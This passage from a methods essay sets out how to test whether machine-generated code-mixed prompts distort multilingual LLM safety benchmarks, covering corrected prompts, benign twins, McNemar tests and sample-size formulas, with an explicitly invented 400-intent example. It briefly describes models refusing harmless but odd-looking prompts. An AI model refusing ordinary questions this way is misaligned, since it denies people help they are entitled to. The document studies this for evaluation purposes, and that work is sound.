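The two effects need different remedies. A better generator would reduce distortion caused by faulty wording. Even a perfect generator that starts from English prompts would not fix distortion caused by the content, so bilinguals would have to write the prompts themselves. The effects could also cancel, and a test without the corrected version would then show no distortion.

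The person who corrects a prompt should see the description, to restore any lost meaning, but not the natural prompt, which might influence the correction. The instructions must also require the corrected prompt to stay code-mixed, because replacing only the three formal nouns in the Saturday example would produce an English sentence with a stray *ek*.

Researchers should log how much each correction changed the prompt. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of people correcting machine translations, uses an edit rate, which is the number of words inserted, deleted, substituted or moved, divided by the sentence length. Replacing three words in a 15-word prompt gives a rate of 0.2. Typical rates differ between languages (Ukrainian needed far more editing than Dutch or Italian), so a rate of 0.2 does not indicate the same quality in every language.

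Corrected text probably keeps some traces of machine generation. *Post-editese* (2019) compared corrected machine translations with translations that people wrote from scratch, and described the corrected ones as "an exacerbated translationese". If the same happens with code-mixed prompts, some faulty wording survives correction, and the test would attribute part of the effect of that wording to content and style.

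### What to match and what to record

Researchers should choose the intent, the language pair, the model and its settings, and the judge before anyone writes a prompt, and keep them the same for all four versions. They should also send the versions in random order over the same days, because providers can change a model without changing its name. In the component study's main analysis, neither provider reported which exact version of its model had answered.

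Script is a harder case. Winata and colleagues note that people often write Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu in Latin letters when they mix them with English, but keep the original script for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The choice of script can affect what a model understands. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) tested how well models sort machine-written support messages by department. On unmixed messages in 12 languages, a multilingual model scored 77 percent and an English-based one 61 percent. On mixed messages in Latin letters, the English-based model scored 85 percent and the multilingual one 79 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. The generator should therefore use the script that most of the writers chose, or produce a version in each script.

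Researchers should record the other features of each prompt without forcing them to match. These include matrix language, length, translation dose, how openly the prompt states its purpose, and the amount of mixing. One measure of mixing, the switch-point fraction, is the number of language switches divided by the number of gaps between words. "Shanivar neeras hai from that perspective" has one switch and five gaps, so its fraction is 0.2.

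Matching these features would remove the differences that the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 8 percent of direct requests and 20 percent of indirect ones, whatever the wording. If half the natural prompts are indirect but only a tenth of the synthetic ones are, the failure rates are 14 and 9.2 percent, so the synthetic prompts understate the risk by 4.8 percentage points. A researcher who kept only pairs with the same directness would report no distortion, even though the benchmark would miss some of the risk to bilingual users, who often write indirectly in this example.

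After the main analysis, the records can help explain the distortion. If it is large where the synthetic prompt has an English matrix and the natural one a Hindi matrix, but small where both have a Hindi matrix, the choice of grammar is a likely cause. This comparison can't prove it, because requests that people phrase with Hindi grammar may differ in other ways.

### Naturalness ratings and harmless twins

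Several bilinguals should rate the naturalness of every mixed prompt, including the human-written ones, without knowing its source. A language model is a poor substitute for these raters. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) found that a model judge tended to rate machine-made Mandarin-English mixes higher than human raters did. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) had somewhat better results with a model judging English-Spanish mixes, but concluded that no automatic measure is adequate when a mix contains errors.

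The naturalness ratings should be used in the analysis, not to filter prompts, because filtering by naturalness removes more of some kinds of request than others. If unnatural wording causes the distortion, the difference in results between a synthetic prompt and its natural partner should shrink as their ratings get closer. If synthetic prompts rated 5 show as much distortion as those rated 2, the cause is probably something else.

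Every harmful intent should also have a benign twin, a harmless intent of similar structure and length, in the same four versions. Without twins, researchers can't tell whether a model recognises harm or just refuses odd-looking text. Suppose the model refuses 10 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in synthetic form than in natural form. If it also refuses 10 points more of the twins, the odd wording has made it more cautious in general, including toward people with ordinary questions. Researchers can also use the twins to check whether the model understands each version.

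A test with 400 harmful intents should have about 400 harmless twins, because a few dozen are too few. The component study had 50 harmless prompts in all nine versions. Its estimated swap effects on them ranged from −8 to +6 points, but none was statistically significant. With 50 prompts, 8 points is a difference of four refusals.

The twins must also seem harmless to the people who would use them. Neuwinger and colleagues built benign prompts by filling the blanks in harmful templates with safe words. Their human raters agreed with 91 percent of the harmful labels but only 65 percent of the benign ones, often because a softened prompt still sounded harmful. A model that refuses such a prompt isn't necessarily overcautious. Bilinguals should therefore check the twins, and researchers should replace the doubtful ones before testing any model.

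The judge should label each response separately for refusal, harmful content and confusion. It can be given the description of the intent instead of the prompt, so that odd wording in the prompt doesn't affect the labels. The main failure rate should be the share of all intents that received a harmful answer, including those where the model was confused. Dropping confused responses would select prompts by how well the model understood them, which depends partly on the wording.

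### An invented test with 400 intents

Suppose a team runs this test on one model and one language pair. The model gives unsafe answers to 24 of the 400 English prompts (6 percent), 44 of the natural code-mixed ones (11 percent) and 64 of the synthetic ones (16 percent). The synthetic gap is 10 points and the natural gap is 5. The distortion is the 5-point difference between them, which is half of the gap that an ordinary benchmark would report.

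Because every intent has both a natural and a synthetic prompt, the team can also count how the answers pair up:

| | Natural: unsafe | Natural: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: unsafe | 26 | 38 | 64 |
| Synthetic: not unsafe | 18 | 318 | 336 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

The two prompts had the same result for 344 of the 400 intents. Of the other 56, called discordant pairs, 38 failed only in synthetic form and 18 failed only in natural form. Only the discordant pairs affect the distortion, which is (38 − 18) / 400, or 5 percentage points.

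McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If the way a prompt was made had no effect on the failure rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 28 of the 56 would fall on each side. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(38 − 18)² / (38 + 18) = 400 / 56 = 7.14

A value this large or larger would occur by chance about 0.75 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.0075.

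The standard error of the distortion is √(56 − 20²/400) / 400, or 1.85 points. The 95 percent interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points. Treating the prompts as two unrelated groups instead of pairs would widen it to 0.3 to 9.7 points. Even if the synthetic gap were exactly 10 points, the distortion could account for anywhere from 14 to 86 percent of it, so "half" is only a rough estimate.

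*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, was too conservative and often missed real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split at each end. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5 percent in these scenarios. In the 400-intent example, the exact p-value is 0.010 and the mid-p value is 0.0075.

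The choice between exact and mid-p tests can change whether a result is significant. The component study used exact tests, and its three 5-point effects narrowly missed significance after correction. With the same counts and correction, mid-p values would be just under 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see any results.

Some of the 56 discordant pairs would be discordant even without artifacts, because models react to ordinary differences in wording. In *RealityTest*, the phrasing of a written question accounted for 26 percent of the variation in whether models disclosed that they were AI, compared with 18 percent for the choice of model. To measure this background variation, the team could have a second bilingual writer produce a natural prompt for some of the intents. If two natural prompts for the same intent gave different results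 12 percent of the time, ordinary differences in wording would account for most of the 14 percent discordance in the example.

### How many intents a test needs

The number of intents depends on the smallest difference the test should detect and on how often the two versions give different results. A common formula for paired proportions is

n = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − d²))² / d²

where d is the difference to detect and ψ (psi) is the share of discordant pairs. The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of a significant result if the true difference is d, at 80 percent.

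To detect a distortion of 5 points with 15 percent discordant pairs:

n = (1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1475)² / 0.0025 = (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

Detecting a distortion of 10 points would take only about 115 intents. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 463 and 110.

The 400-intent test was therefore a little small. With 14 percent of its pairs discordant, it had about a 76 percent chance of detecting a true distortion of 5 points.

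The discordant share isn't known in advance, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its range for two medical tests on the same patients. The share is at least the difference between the two rates, and at most what it would be if the results were unrelated. For failure rates of 11 and 16 percent, that range is 5 to 23.5 percent. At the upper end, the test would need about 735 intents. A team can count the discordant pairs partway through, without looking at which version failed, and then adjust the number of intents.

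Kotawala also describes how researchers can easily end up with about half the sample they need. Several common sample-size calculators, including G*Power, are designed for two separate groups, and the mistake is to multiply the result for one group by a correction for pairing. Here, researchers who did this would stop at roughly 235 intents and have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the 5-point distortion.

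The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if each volunteer writes many prompts. Suppose each volunteer writes ten, and the natural-synthetic differences for one writer's prompts have a correlation of 0.1. The required number of pairs then rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 890. Recruiting more writers and having each write fewer prompts reduces the problem. Collecting several answers to each prompt helps less, because it averages out the model's randomness but adds no new intents or writers. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) takes that randomness into account.

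Separating the causes of the distortion takes even more data. Suppose the corrected prompts in the example produced 50 unsafe answers, or 12.5 percent. Faulty wording would then account for 3.5 of the 5 percentage points, and content and style for the other 1.5. With 10 percent discordant pairs in each comparison, detecting the effect of wording would take about 640 intents, and detecting the effect of content and style would take about 3,500. A test with 400 intents can measure the total distortion reasonably well, but it can detect an individual cause only if its effect is large.

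These numbers are for a single language pair. A team that wants separate results for Hindi-English, Spanish-English and Arabic-English needs about 470 intents for each pair. Researchers should also publish the smallest difference their test could detect, as Khan and K S did for *PolyRoute*. With only 156 mixed messages, they could not tell whether the English-based model's 6-point lead was real.

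### Volunteers and real users

Volunteers who write harmful prompts on request don't actually want the harmful answer, and they may not know the slang of the subject. They may also write more politely or more crudely than someone with a real purpose, and they won't rephrase a request after a refusal unless the study asks them to. Some won't do the task as intended. In *RealityTest*, 37 percent of the responses did not openly probe whether the other party was an AI, partly because participants misunderstood the instructions (one wrote "I would ask if it was an AI"). A bilingual reviewer should check whether each natural prompt expresses the intent, but should not reject it merely for being indirect.

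Real conversations would be better evidence of how people write. Researchers could start from mixed prompts in chat logs and translate them into English. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* translated in this direction to build its English-Spanish training data, so the mixed side was completely natural. In a safety test, however, the English prompts would then contain translation artifacts. Harmful mixed prompts are also probably rare in logs, and publishing them raises privacy problems.

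Researchers can partly check the volunteers' harmful prompts by comparing the benign twins that volunteers wrote with real harmless mixed messages, which are much easier to obtain from consenting users than harmful ones. If the twins are much longer or switch languages more often than the real messages, the harmful prompts probably have the same fault. If the two sets look alike, there is some reason to think the harmful prompts are realistic too, though people may write differently when they want something they expect the chatbot to refuse.

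One dataset also represents few communities. Hindi-English as students in Delhi write it may differ from that of older people in Mumbai or families in London, and a panel recruited online will miss people who rarely use recruitment sites. Researchers should report the writers' ages, locations and language backgrounds, and should not extend the result to other language pairs. A distortion of 5 points would also apply only to the generator and model tested, because a different generator would produce different faults and a newer model might handle the same faults better.
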